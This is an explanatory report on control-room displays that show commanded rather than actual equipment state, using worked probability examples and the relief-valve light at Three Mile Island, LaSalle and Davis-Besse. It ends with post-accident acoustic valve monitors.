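# Displays that report what the automation believes rather than the actual state of the world

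## What a status display can report and which failures it hides

A status display is a light, gauge, message or screen symbol that shows the condition of something out of view, such as a valve in a reactor building, a flap on a wing or a file on a distant server. These displays multiplied as people were moved away from the things they control by automation, meaning equipment and software that carry out actions without a person performing each one. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) describes a paper mill whose operators once walked the floor, smelling and hearing the process, and later watched it from a soundproofed glass room above. From there, they could follow only the parts of the process that engineers had connected to the displays.

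A light on a control panel can show a valve's actual position or only the command sent to the valve, and the two kinds of light can look identical. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief-valve light that showed only the command misled the operators. The same question of what a display actually reflects now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks and then report how the tasks went, and with previews, which show what an AI system plans to do.

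The "state" of a piece of equipment can mean four things. The *actual state* is the equipment's real condition. The *commanded state* is the condition the automation has ordered, whether or not the order took effect. The *sensed state* is the condition reported by an instrument that measures the equipment itself. The *estimated state*, also called the automation's belief, is the condition the automation has worked out from commands, sensors and assumptions.

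### One valve, from decision to display

When a computer decides to close a motor-driven valve on a water pipe, it sends a command as a voltage on a cable. The voltage starts the actuator, an electric motor, which turns a threaded stem that lowers a disc across the pipe. A sensor, perhaps a switch that trips when the disc reaches the bottom, then sends a signal back. Software combines that signal with others into an estimate, and a display shows the estimate as a lamp or a word on a screen.

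An engineer can attach an indicator at any of these links. The indicator responds to what happened up to that link and does not show any failure after it.

| Where the indicator attaches | What it reports | Failures it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's decision or the operator's switch | Someone or something asked for the valve to close | A cut cable, a dead motor, a jammed or broken valve |
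| The command signal at the valve | The order arrived | A dead motor, a jammed or broken valve |
| The motor or the stem | The machinery moved | A disc that has come off the stem |
| The disc | The disc sits across the pipe | A worn seat that lets water past |
| The flow in the pipe | Water is moving or it isn't | A valve still open behind a pump that has stopped |

A status light that responds to the command signal can hide a valve's failure to open. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes an explosion in a US Air Force system after a relief valve failed to open. The operator had sent the command to open it, and two lights on the control board came on, one for position and one for "open". The operator believed the valve had opened and so left shut a secondary valve intended for this emergency. Investigators later found that the light circuit detected only a signal at the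 valve, not the valve's position.

The third row is less obvious because a light on the stem seems to show the valve's actual position. Workers at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois discovered such a fault during a refuelling outage in February 2017, when they tried to refill the piping of an emergency system that sprays water onto the reactor core and the water would not go through. *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2017) explains that the disc of the injection valve had separated from its stem while fully lowered. The motor could turn the stem as if to raise the disc, but the disc would stay where it was. Any indicator that took its signal from the motor or the stem would therefore have shown the valve opening when it had not.

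In 2013, an owners' group had recommended diagnostic tests and monitoring of stem rotation. Workers at LaSalle ran the diagnostic tests in 2015 and found no problems, and they tested the valve again, using the stem-rotation guidance, three days before the pipe failed to fill. Another plant owner took apart 26 valves of this design and found problems in 24. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, issued a notice that covered LaSalle and six other events. According to Nuclear Engineering International, American engineering codes already require workers to go to each valve that has a remote indicator and observe it at least once every two years, and the NRC wants plants to back up the indicator lights with other evidence, such as flow meter readings.

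A flow meter used this way gives a *proxy measurement*, a reading of one quantity from which people infer another. The meter detects the separated disc and the worn seat. It also responds to everything else that affects flow, so a zero reading may mean a closed valve, an idle pump or a blockage upstream. Moving an indicator further along the chain therefore lets it detect more failures but leaves some ambiguity about which one has occurred.

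Other failures occur in the feedback from the equipment to the person. The valve may be working properly and the person still gets the wrong state. Leveson mentions a nuclear plant that replaced the analog unit behind its alarm screens with a digital one, on the argument that the function was the same. The screens went blank when the old unit failed, which nobody could miss, but they froze on the last picture when the new one failed. In the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, the fault was in the automation's estimate of the rocket's state. The attitude-control software took an error message from the navigation unit as flight data and steered accordingly.

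The commanded and actual states can also differ when a command is carried out late. Leveson describes a test of a B-1A bomber in which an engineer in the cockpit ordered the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic working on it had a mechanical lock in place. The door stayed open, but the command remained active. When the mechanic removed the lock hours later, the door closed and killed a worker. During those hours, a light showing the commanded state would have indicated that the door was closed when it was open.

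Under NUREG-0700, the guidelines the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review control rooms, every display should make clear whether it shows "demand" status, the state that someone has ordered, or "actual" status. This report calls the guideline's "actual" status sensed status, because the screen shows what an instrument detects at the valve. The gap between sensed status and the valve's true state matters less than it might seem, as some arithmetic shows.

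### What a reading is worth

Suppose the valve sticks open after 2% of close commands (the figures in this example are illustrative). The operator orders it closed, looks at an indicator, and wants to know the chance that the valve is still open.

A light wired to the command signal tells the operator only that the command was sent. It goes out whether the valve closes or sticks, so the chance that the valve is stuck stays at 2%.

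Now replace the light with a position sensor. It wrongly shows "closed" for 5% of open valves and correctly shows "closed" for 99% of closed ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of a stuck valve that shows "closed" by the chance of any valve that shows "closed":

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.001 / 0.9712 ≈ 0.1%

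So an imperfect sensor, one that misses a stuck valve one time in twenty, still makes the operator's worry about twenty times smaller.

Then there are clues that hardly discriminate. Say the valve releases hot water, and a warm pipe downstream accompanies 95% of stuck valves. That sounds like a good alarm until one learns that the pipe is also warm after 50% of successful closures, because hot water passed through it a moment ago. A warm pipe raises the chance from 2% to about 3.7%, and no further. Counting 10,000 close commands makes the comparison plain:

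| What the operator observes | Stuck valves (200) | Closed valves (9,800) | Chance the valve is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command light out | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Position sensor shows "closed" | 10 | 9,702 | 0.1% |
| Position sensor shows "open" | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| Pipe warm | 190 | 4,900 | 3.7% |
| Pipe cool | 10 | 4,900 | 0.2% |

When the sensor shows "open", it is wrong about a third of the time because healthy closures are much more common than stuck valves. Operators who see enough of these false warnings may start to discount the true ones. The pipe's temperature is nearly useless as evidence when the pipe is warm, but fairly informative when it is cool.

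The information in each reading depends on the ratio of how often a stuck valve produces it to how often a closed valve does. For the sensor's "closed" reading, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.99, or about one to twenty. For the warm pipe, it is 1.9 to one. For the command light, it is exactly one, and improving or maintaining the light can't change that because it is connected to the command rather than the valve.

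An operator is worst off when they mistake a command light for a position sensor. When the light goes out, they put the chance that the valve is open at 0.1%, when it is really 2%. If they then find that the pipe is warm, someone who understood the light would raise the estimate to 3.7%, enough to justify a closer look at a dangerous valve. The mistaken operator reasons correctly from the wrong starting estimate, reaches only 0.2%, and attributes the warmth to water that has already passed through. The initial misreading leads the operator to give too little weight to every later clue.

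### When the check shares the fault

The natural remedy is to give the automation and the operator's display separate position sensors. If each sensor has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will miss the same stuck valve only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). When both show "closed", the chance that the valve is open drops to about 0.005%, or one in 19,000.

The benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. A *shared failure* is one fault that makes both the automation and the display meant to check it wrong in the same way. If both sensors draw on a single switch, the second adds nothing and the chance is back at 0.1%. If one misreading in five comes from a common cause that affects both sensors, and the rest are independent, the chance is about 0.024%, more than four times the figure for independent sensors. Adding a third and fourth sensor exposed to the same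 common cause will not bring it below about 0.02%.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the failure. If the stem of the LaSalle valve had two switches with separate cables and power supplies, a blown fuse would disable only one of them. But neither switch would detect that the disc had come off the stem, because both sense only the stem's position.

The Air Force explosion shows how a safety analysis can miss this. Leveson reports that the engineers' extensive quantitative study of the design assumed both relief valves were unlikely to fail together. If each valve has the illustrative 2% chance of failing, the study's reasoning gives a 0.04% chance that both fail. But the operator would open the second valve only after learning that the first had failed, and the light could not show that. If the first valve stuck, the second would stay closed even if it worked, so the chance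 of having no relief was 2%. The use of the second valve depended on what the operator knew about the first, which a diagram of the plumbing doesn't show.

Physical damage can create the same kind of link. Leveson writes that when an engine and its mounting tore off the wing of a DC-10 airliner, the break cut hydraulic lines and control cables and disabled both the signal for mismatched flaps and a stall warning light. The same damage that affected the wing surfaces also removed the warnings about them. Leveson thinks the crew might have saved the aircraft had they known about the problem.

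In a contrasting case, computers at the American missile-warning headquarters indicated a major nuclear attack in June 1980. A failed chip had been putting twos in place of zeros in a routine message that gave the number of missiles detected. Officers contacted the warning sensors directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and cancelled the alert. They could do this because their direct connection to the sensors did not pass through the faulty equipment. Leveson adds that many of these connections were disappearing because of the mistaken belief that computer displays were enough.

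### Why the evidence goes missing

None of this is difficult to engineer, yet designers keep leaving out the evidence that people need. Norman argues that they do so because the automation can work without it. A designer whose job is to make a device control something has finished once the device controls it, so feedback to the human looks like an extra. The feedback becomes necessary when the equipment fails or meets a situation that nobody planned for. Norman points out that if neither could happen, there would be no reason to keep the human at all.

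Norman argues more broadly that people blame automation for accidents whose real cause is poor feedback. In one of his cases, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, a three-engine jet was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further. The captain saw that the wheel was turned to the right only after the flight engineer noticed that the fuel level in one tank was dropping while all the engines were drawing on a different tank.

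The wheel was a good indicator, and it moved in plain view of three people. Norman took part in an informal rerun of the leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer there also missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. Connecting a display at the right link is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient, because someone also has to notice the reading. Norman admits that nobody knew how to ensure this in general, and he warns against the obvious method of adding alarms.

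Norman uses a thought experiment to separate feedback from automation. A captain hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's seat, both are automation, but the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, while the autopilot gives no such report. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but another of Norman's cases counts against it. In a 1979 commuter crash on Cape Cod, the captain had become incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack, and the first officer took the silence for the captain's usual manner. Norman uses the crash to show, correctly, that feedback can fail without automation. The crash also shows that a human at the controls may not provide the running commentary that the thought experiment relies on.

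Leveson, a safety engineer, starts from control theory. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a *process model*, a representation of how the system's variables relate, what their current values are, and how the system can change. These models range from a thermostat's, which holds little more than the room temperature and the setting, to an air traffic controller's, which is enormous. Feedback keeps the model up to date. Accidents tend to happen when the model doesn't match the process, so that the controller issues a harmful command, omits a needed one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. For instance, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines.

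A model can be wrong from the start, or go wrong because feedback is missing, late or badly processed. Leveson describes one common way this happens, in which the controller sends a command and then assumes it was carried out. The commanded state is then recorded as the estimated state, and a display that draws on the estimate will show the operator the same error. She recommends that feedback detect the effect of a command on the process, not just its arrival at the equipment. After a restart, software should set each variable to "unknown" until fresh evidence comes in, and every reading should expire after a set time.

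Nearly any accident fits this description after the fact, since somebody's model is usually wrong somewhere. The idea is more useful in design, where applying it requires an engineer to ask, for each variable that matters, which signal updates it and what happens if that signal never comes.

*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) distinguishes three levels at which people control things: practised skills, rules that tie a familiar cue to a response, and reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. An interface should support all three without forcing anyone to work at a harder level than the task demands. A lamp for each valve supports the rules well enough, because the operator can move to the next step when the lamp goes out, but it gives very little help to someone who suspects that the lamp is wrong.

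A view of the constraints on the process helps at that point. *Ecological Interface Design* (2000), a later chapter on the premises of the approach, includes among these constraints the purposes of the system, physical laws, and the physical process and form of the equipment. Conservation of mass is a simple example. If 50 gallons a minute flow into a tank and every outlet is shut, the tank must gain 50 gallons a minute. When a display shows the inflow, outflow and level together, the operator can see that something is wrong if the level does not rise, even if every valve lamp shows "closed". The fuel leak was a similar case, in which a tank was losing fuel that no engine was drawing. Norman thought that catching such anomalies in general would take an intelligent machine able to reason about the aircraft's systems. An interface built on constraints instead leaves the reasoning to the person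 and is designed to make it easy.

A constraint can expose a failure that no sensor was fitted to detect, including the separated disc. It doesn't by itself identify the faulty part, though, and the balance depends on several instruments, each with its own errors. Experimenters have used simulators to test how well people perform with such interfaces when a sensor is wrong.

### Does any display show the world?

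Someone may object that the distinction between sensed and commanded states is naive because no display shows the actual state. The stem switch is reliable only if the disc is still on the stem, and the flow meter only if the pump is running. Leveson's example is the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which calculates the distance to another aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time and relies on a measured altitude that may differ from the true one. On this view, the command light is also an estimate, based on the assumption that valves move as commanded, and a sensed state is just an estimate with fewer steps.

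Every status display rests on assumptions and can't reveal a failure that violates them, but displays differ in what they assume and therefore in which failures they hide. The command light assumes that the valve obeyed the command, which is what the operator is trying to find out. The stem switch assumes only that the parts of the valve are still joined. If they are, it will reveal a dead motor, a cut cable or a jam. In the worked example, the ratio is one for the command light and one to twenty for the stem switch. A plant can measure this difference without direct access to the world by jamming a test valve and checking whether the light changes.

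Under NUREG-0700, a change in a display should correspond to one state of the plant, and a display that permits more than one interpretation is ambiguous. An extinguished command light is ambiguous because the valve could be closed or stuck open, the two states the operator most needs to tell apart.

The command lamp is still useful when it sits beside a position lamp and both are labeled. If the position lamp still shows "open" after an order to close, the operator knows that the order went out and that the fault is downstream, in the cable, the motor, the valve or the position sensor.

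## The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The water in the second reactor at Three Mile Island was close to 600°F, and it stayed liquid because the plant kept it at more than 2,100 pounds per square inch (psi). A tall tank called the *pressurizer* controlled that pressure. Steam above the water in the tank acted as a cushion when the water in the rest of the loop expanded or shrank. If the pressure rose too far, a *pilot-operated relief valve* at the top of the pressurizer opened automatically and let steam out through a discharge pipe into a drain tank. If the relief valve failed to close, operators could shut a second valve on the same line, the block valve, from the control room.

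### Two hours and eighteen minutes

Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with the reactor at 97% power, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Without that supply, the steam generators removed less heat from the reactor's water, which grew hotter, expanded and compressed the steam cushion. At 2,255 psi the relief valve opened, as designed. The pressure kept rising to 2,355 psi, where the reactor shut down automatically, and then it fell. At 2,205 psi, about 15 seconds into the event, the control system cut the power that held the relief valve open, but the valve stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

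| Time | What happened in the plant | Relief-valve light |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 | Pressure reaches 2,255 psi and the relief valve opens | On |
| About 15 seconds in | Pressure falls to 2,205 psi, the power goes off, the valve stays open | Off |
| 4:11 | An alarm signals water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building | Off |
| 4:15 | The overfilled drain tank bursts its safety diaphragm | Off |
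| About 5:20 | The main coolant pumps begin to draw in steam along with water | Off |
| Soon after 6:00 | The top of the reactor core is above the water | Off |
| About 6:19 | A newly arrived member of the next shift has the block valve shut | Off |

By then about 32,000 gallons of coolant had escaped, according to Mitchell Rogovin's inquiry for the NRC. Shutting the block valve stopped the leak, but the reactor was still short of water, and the staff did not realize how short. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Almost all of the radioactive iodine that left the fuel stayed inside the plant.

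### What the light was connected to

A pilot-operated valve uses the reactor's own pressure to move its main disc. The control system sends current to a solenoid, an electromagnet, which opens a small pilot valve. The pilot vents a chamber behind the main disc, and steam pressure then pushes the disc open. When the current stops, the pilot should close, pressure should rebuild in the chamber, and the disc should return to its seat.

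The light on the control panel was lit while current reached the solenoid and dark otherwise. It was a command light, so the pilot valve and the main disc had no effect on it. Its label read "Light on - RC-RV2 open", using the plant's designation for the valve, and defined only the lit state. The operators took a dark light to mean a shut valve, which seems the natural reading. But a dark light was equally consistent with a stuck pilot valve, a stuck main disc or a dead bulb.

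The light was a response to an earlier failure. The relief valve had stuck open in 1978, during the plant's start-up testing, and the President's Commission found that workers installed the light afterwards. Because the light was connected to the solenoid, it could reveal a control circuit that wrongly kept the current on. But it could not detect a valve that stayed open after the current went off, because it showed the same thing as it did after a normal closure.

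IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary*, from the chemical engineers' professional institution, states that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position. This principle was known before the 1979 accident. The NRC hired the Essex Corporation, a human factors firm, to study how the control room had affected the crew. Essex drew up timelines of plant events and operators' actions, and used a full-scale mock-up of the control room to examine the panels as an operator would have seen them. In its report, NUREG/CR-1270, Essex found that the light broke a rule in MIL-STD-1472B, the American military's design standard for equipment that people operate. The rule requires a change in a display to signify a change in what the equipment is doing, not merely that someone or something has operated a control.

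The finding shows that this kind of fault and its remedy were known before the light was installed, but nobody was looking for it. It does not show that anyone broke the law, because the standard did not bind power companies. The President's Commission reports that Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had never systematically evaluated whether the control room would meet the needs of a serious accident.

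Regulators also overlooked the relief valve. The NRC concentrated its safety reviews on equipment labeled "safety-related". Equipment without the label was exempt from testing and backup requirements and, ordinarily, from inspection. The utility initially decided which parts received the label. According to the President's Commission, the relief valve at Three Mile Island was not considered safety-related because it had a block valve behind it, and the block valve was not considered safety-related because it had a relief valve in front of it.

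Each half of that argument assumes that the other valve is a working backup. The block valve could work as a backup only if someone knew that the relief valve had stuck, as with the second valve in the Air Force explosion. The light was therefore part of the backup, although no one had classified it as such.

The operators also did not know how often such valves failed. Before the accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the Three Mile Island reactors. The President's Commission found that the company had not informed its customers of these failures or highlighted them in its own training. Even an operator who understood the wiring would have needed the valve's failure record to decide whether a dark light was worth worrying about.

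### Clues the crew could explain away

The nearest thing to a check on the light was a temperature sensor on the discharge pipe, since hot fluid rushing through an open valve heats the pipe. Its indicator was behind a seven-foot-high instrument panel, out of sight of anyone at the main controls, and was not among the instruments meant for use after an accident. The plant computer could also provide the reading, and operators requested it from there.

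The high temperature in the relief valve's discharge pipe was weak evidence of an emergency because the pipe had already been hot for weeks. The relief valve or a nearby valve leaked a little in normal running. Plant procedures required operators to shut the block valve if the pipe went above 130°F, but the President's Commission found that they had left it open even though the pipe was well above that temperature. The relief valve had also opened at the start of the event, and the shift supervisor later testified that he attributed the high temperature to heat left over from a brief opening.

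The pipe temperature reached about 285°F during the accident, which might have helped the operators recognize that the valve was open. Steam cools as it expands through a valve and settles at the boiling point of water for the pressure downstream, which is 212°F at atmospheric pressure and about 280°F at 50 psi. A wide-open valve therefore produces a reading only moderately above that of a leaky one. Someone without training might reasonably expect the pipe to get nearly as hot as the steam in the pressurizer, which is at about 650°F. The Commission found that the utility had not given its operators adequate information about the temperatures to expect in the pipe after the valve opened.

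The drain tank at the end of the pipe offered a second check. Its level and pressure would not have kept rising for several minutes if the valve had closed after a few seconds. But the tank's gauges were on a panel behind the main one, and the clearest evidence, the high pressure, was lost when the diaphragm burst at 4:15 and opened the tank to the surrounding building. An operator who checked the gauges half an hour into the accident would have seen no sign of high pressure.

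After the diaphragm burst, the temperature and pressure in the reactor building rose and water collected at the bottom. These signs strongly suggested a leak but did not show which pipe it was coming from, and a crew that had already ruled out the relief valve had no reason to recheck it first.

The most damaging reading came from a gauge that correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer. Operators used it to judge whether the whole reactor had enough water, because the plant had no instrument that showed the level around the core. This works in most leaks, because water drains out of the pressurizer and the level and pressure fall together. But when the hole is at the very top of the pressurizer, steam escapes first, the pressure there drops, and water from the rest of the loop surges up to fill the space. As the pressure falls further, the hot water near the core begins to boil,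 and the steam pushes still more water toward the pressurizer, so the level there rises while the reactor empties.

Training had taught the operators to fear a high water level in the pressurizer. If water fills the pressurizer completely, which operators call "going solid", the steam cushion disappears and small changes in temperature can cause large swings in pressure. When the emergency injection pumps started automatically and the level kept climbing, the crew concluded that the pumps were overfilling the system. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

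The crew had two instruments that could have exposed the mistake. The boiling point of water depends on its pressure, so temperature and pressure readings together show whether the water can still be liquid. At 580°F, water stays liquid at the plant's normal pressure but boils once the pressure drops to about 1,300 psi. Vicente and Rasmussen would later want interfaces to display this sort of physical constraint. At Three Mile Island, an operator had to suspect boiling, read both values and compare them with a table. The operators knew of the concept, but the President's Commission found that they had never been specifically trained in the dangers of boiling in the core, even though the utility believed it had happened at the same plant a year earlier.

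All of this competed for the crew's attention with more than 100 alarms that went off early in the accident, and the crew could not silence the trivial ones. One supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms had always been lit even in normal operation, so a lit alarm did not by itself mean that anything had changed. The printer that logged the alarms jammed at one point and ran more than an hour and a half behind events, so the log printed at 5:45 described the plant at about 4:15.

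Unlike the relief valve, two valves in the emergency water supply to the steam generators had lights that showed their actual position. These valves were shut when they should have been open, perhaps left that way after a test two days earlier. The lights showed this correctly, but an operator who saw that the emergency pumps were running missed them. A maintenance tag hanging on the panel covered one set.

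### Temperatures beyond the end of the scale

Several instruments went off scale during the accident because their designers had chosen ranges suited to normal operation. The President's Commission found that this deprived the operators of highly significant diagnostic information. A needle at its upper stop shows that the quantity is at least that high, but not how much higher it is or whether it is still rising.

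Thermocouples, a type of electrical temperature sensor, measured the temperature of the water leaving the core. The plant computer printed readings up to 700°F as numbers and anything higher as a row of question marks. Question marks ordinarily suggest a failed sensor, but here they could also mean that the core was hot enough to destroy its fuel, the condition operators most urgently needed to recognize.

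The computer printed the row of question marks because its program discarded sensor signals outside the range its programmers expected. Leveson recommends showing "unknown" when there is no fresh evidence about a variable, but here the sensors were still sending signals, and the program could have printed "Above 700°F" in the same space.

Later that morning, workers went behind the computer and measured the thermocouple signals directly. Some corresponded to temperatures at or above 2,550°F, the melting point of the thermocouples' materials. Other sensors gave far lower values, and supervisors distrusted the whole set. Their doubt had some basis, since a sensor at its melting point is unreliable, but no harmless state of the reactor would explain such readings. By treating them as a fault, the supervisors dismissed the best evidence of the morning. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at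 the time of the accident, wrote in 2009 that he and his colleagues did not learn of the measurements for five weeks.

Investigators had better information than the crew, largely by luck. Babcock & Wilcox had fitted a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, and much of the data used in later analyses came from it. The NRC did not require plants to have one. Even so, investigators could only estimate the condition of the core. The Commission cited an NRC study that put the melted fuel at between zero and a few tons, and warned that nobody would know until workers recovered the core. When workers opened the reactor vessel years later, they found that roughly half of the fuel had melted.

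### How much the light explains

The President's Commission found that the operators relied on the light, believed that the valve had closed, and did not heed the other indications, so the leak ran for more than two hours. But it also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the crew had left the emergency injection alone.

The leak averaged about 230 gallons a minute, or 32,000 gallons in 138 minutes. Full injection supplied 1,000 gallons a minute, over four times as much, but the reduced flow supplied less than 100. These figures are rough, because the leak rate varied with the pressure and other pipes also added and removed water, but they show that reducing the injection flow turned a wide margin over the leak into a shortfall.

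The operators at Three Mile Island reduced the flow mainly because of the pressurizer level, and there is good evidence that operators could make the same decision without that plant's relief-valve light. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The operators there also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level. They shut the block valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, and the event had no serious consequences.

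The different outcomes at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island can't be attributed entirely to the two extra hours the Three Mile Island crew took to diagnose the problem. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and the heat a reactor gives off after shutdown depends on how much power it had been producing. On that basis alone, the Three Mile Island core had roughly eleven times as much heat to remove. The two crews also had different control panels and procedures. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core.

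The timing at Three Mile Island is better evidence for the value of early diagnosis. That reactor was at 97% power, and its core stayed under water for about two hours despite the leak and the reduced injection. At the average leak rate, shutting the block valve after 20 minutes would have limited the loss to about 4,600 gallons. The early rate was probably higher than the average, but the core would still have been well covered, and the crew would have had much longer to correct its other mistake.

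The core damage needed both errors. Correcting either one early enough would probably have saved the fuel, so the light cannot be assigned a percentage of the blame. The counterfactual about injection is more certain, because it depends on how much water the pumps could deliver. The one about the light depends on how several people would have responded to a different lamp, and the plant's record gives some reason for doubt. These operators had worked for weeks with a hot discharge pipe and an open block valve, against their own procedure. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone shut the block valve. A lamp that still read "open" after the command to close would have been a much plainer signal than a warm pipe, and most crews would surely have acted on it, but nobody has tested that with this crew and these procedures.

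The person who recognized the leak had just arrived for the new shift at six in the morning. The light was still dark, and the discharge pipe and drain tank provided much the same evidence as they had during the night, but the newcomer had not spent two hours explaining the hot pipe as leftover heat. One case proves little about the light's influence, and evidence of the leak had been accumulating in the meantime, but the case fits the earlier calculation for an operator who mistakes a command light for a position sensor. It also shows that the control room contained enough information for a correct diagnosis.

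Events after 6:19 are evidence against blaming the light too much. The leak was closed by then, so any false belief about the relief valve no longer mattered, but the core went on overheating because the staff still believed it had enough water. That belief had come from a different instrument, so correcting the one about the valve left it in place.

The two major studies differed on the cause. The Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. Essex concluded that the operators' errors came from inadequate equipment, presentation of information, procedures and training, and not from deficiencies in the operators. These positions are closer than they sound, because the Commission also describes training that left the operators unprepared and a control room that could confuse them. Essex identifies the conditions that produced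 the operator action the Commission emphasizes, which was the last step before the damage. They would disagree only about whether another competent crew, with the same panel and training, would have done better.

Most of the evidence on that question supports Essex. The crew at Davis-Besse made the same mistake with the injection pumps. Several people had also predicted it. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident, an NRC official pointed out the likely error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also owned nuclear plants, analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Since outsiders could foresee the error from the design and training alone, the personal qualities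 of the people on duty that night explain little of it.

The written procedures support the same reading. According to an NRC document from December 1979, they gave no guidance on overriding emergency injection once it had started automatically, or on when to stop the main coolant pumps if the pressure was low and the temperature and level were high. Essex remarked that such procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age". Essex's timeline and mock-up can establish what the crew could see and when, but not that a better light or better instructions would have changed what the crew did.

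The President's Commission lists the light as one of six failures to gather, analyze or act on safety information, along with the unheeded warnings, the nine stuck valves that went unreported and the lack of training on boiling. The Commission judged that timely attention to all six would probably have prevented the accident. The light was among the cheapest to fix, and the NRC later required a direct indication of relief-valve position at every plant.

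## Reactor operating records after direct valve indication was required

The obvious remedy for the indicator light at Three Mile Island was to take its signal from the valve itself. In 1980 the NRC required this in item II.D.3 of the TMI Action Plan, its list of reforms after the accident. According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, the item called on every licensed reactor and license applicant to show the positions of the relief and safety valves on the reactor's cooling system in the control room.

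Relief valves stuck open often enough to justify a measure such as direct indication. In *Comments on Safety/Relief Valve Position Monitors*, a letter to the NRC from a utility in Washington State, Renberger (1980) cited five failures to close in about 230 openings at pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. That is about 2%, but the count of failures was probably low, because the President's Commission had found nine stuck valves at plants from one manufacturer alone.

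### Listening to the discharge pipe

Most of the new indicators at pressurized-water reactors were acoustic monitors. Steam rushing through an open valve makes the discharge pipe vibrate. A sensor strapped to the pipe contains a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a small electric charge when the vibration squeezes it. Electronics amplify the charge, filter out the frequencies where ordinary plant noise is loudest, and measure the strength of the remaining signal. When that strength exceeds a set threshold, a light in the control room changes from "closed" to "open".

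*Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (Hartman, 1980) reported tests of six types of valve for the Electric Power Research Institute. The acoustic signal was 100 to 1,000 times stronger with a valve open than shut, depending on the type. During one test at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, a valve failed to seat fully after opening, and the instruments detected the leak at once.

Hartman recorded most of the open valves on test stands but the background noise at two power plants, so the ratios combine measurements from different places. Hartman's employer had also built some of the equipment. But the gap is a hundredfold, so neither point casts much doubt on the monitors' ability to tell an open valve from a shut one. The monitors are not as good at showing how much steam is escaping. When the pressure behind one valve fell by 75%, which would have cut the flow steeply, the signal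 fell by only 30%.

An acoustic monitor senses flow rather than valve position. The block valve is upstream of the relief valve, so once an operator shuts it, the pipe goes quiet whether or not the relief valve is still open. Low-frequency sound travels well along a pipe, so an open valve can trigger the monitor on a neighboring valve. Hartman found that the high-frequency signal dropped by a factor of about 30 over nine feet, which makes that signal better for identifying which valve is open.

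### Davis-Besse, June 9, 1985

In 1985, the relief valve failed to close at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where one had stuck open in 1977. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) counts twelve malfunctions in about half an hour. At 1:35 a.m., with the reactor at 90% power, one of the two main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Valves on the main steam lines then closed when they should have stayed open, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump.

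An operator tried to start the emergency feedwater system early but pressed the wrong two buttons, which signaled that both steam generators had burst pipes. The control system then shut off the water to both. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake in about a minute. By then both emergency pumps had shut down automatically because they were running too fast, and two valves that should have reopened after the correction stayed shut. The steam generators boiled almost dry, and the water in the reactor heated up by about 4°F a minute.

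The rising pressure opened the relief valve twice, for about three seconds each time, and it closed correctly. The operator in charge of that part of the panel was away from his station both times. Soon after he returned, at 1:51:18, the valve opened a third time and did not close.

The operator had a red "open" light and a green "close" light, both controlled by a switch on the solenoid's plunger, the moving part that works the pilot valve. These lights responded one step later in the sequence than the light at Three Mile Island, which responded to the current in the solenoid, but they still did not show the position of the pilot valve or the main disc. The NRC team classed them as command indicators because they showed that the valve should be closed, not whether it was.

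The operator did not look at the acoustic monitor, which was on a separate panel about seven feet to his left. He looked instead at the water level in the pressurizer, which seemed steady, and concluded from his simulator training that the valve had closed. According to a later NRC account, he relied on steady pressure, but the plant's data rule that out because they show the pressure falling from 2,435 to about 2,140 psi in 24 seconds. Pressurizer level had also misled the crew at Three Mile Island, where the leak was also at the top of the pressurizer.

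He noticed the falling pressure but had two harmless explanations for it. He had fully opened a spray valve to lower the pressure, and water had just begun to reach a steam generator again. He closed the spray valve and, as a precaution, the block valve, 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened. About two minutes later he reopened the block valve so that the relief valve would be available if needed, again without checking the monitor. By luck, the relief valve had closed by itself in the meantime.

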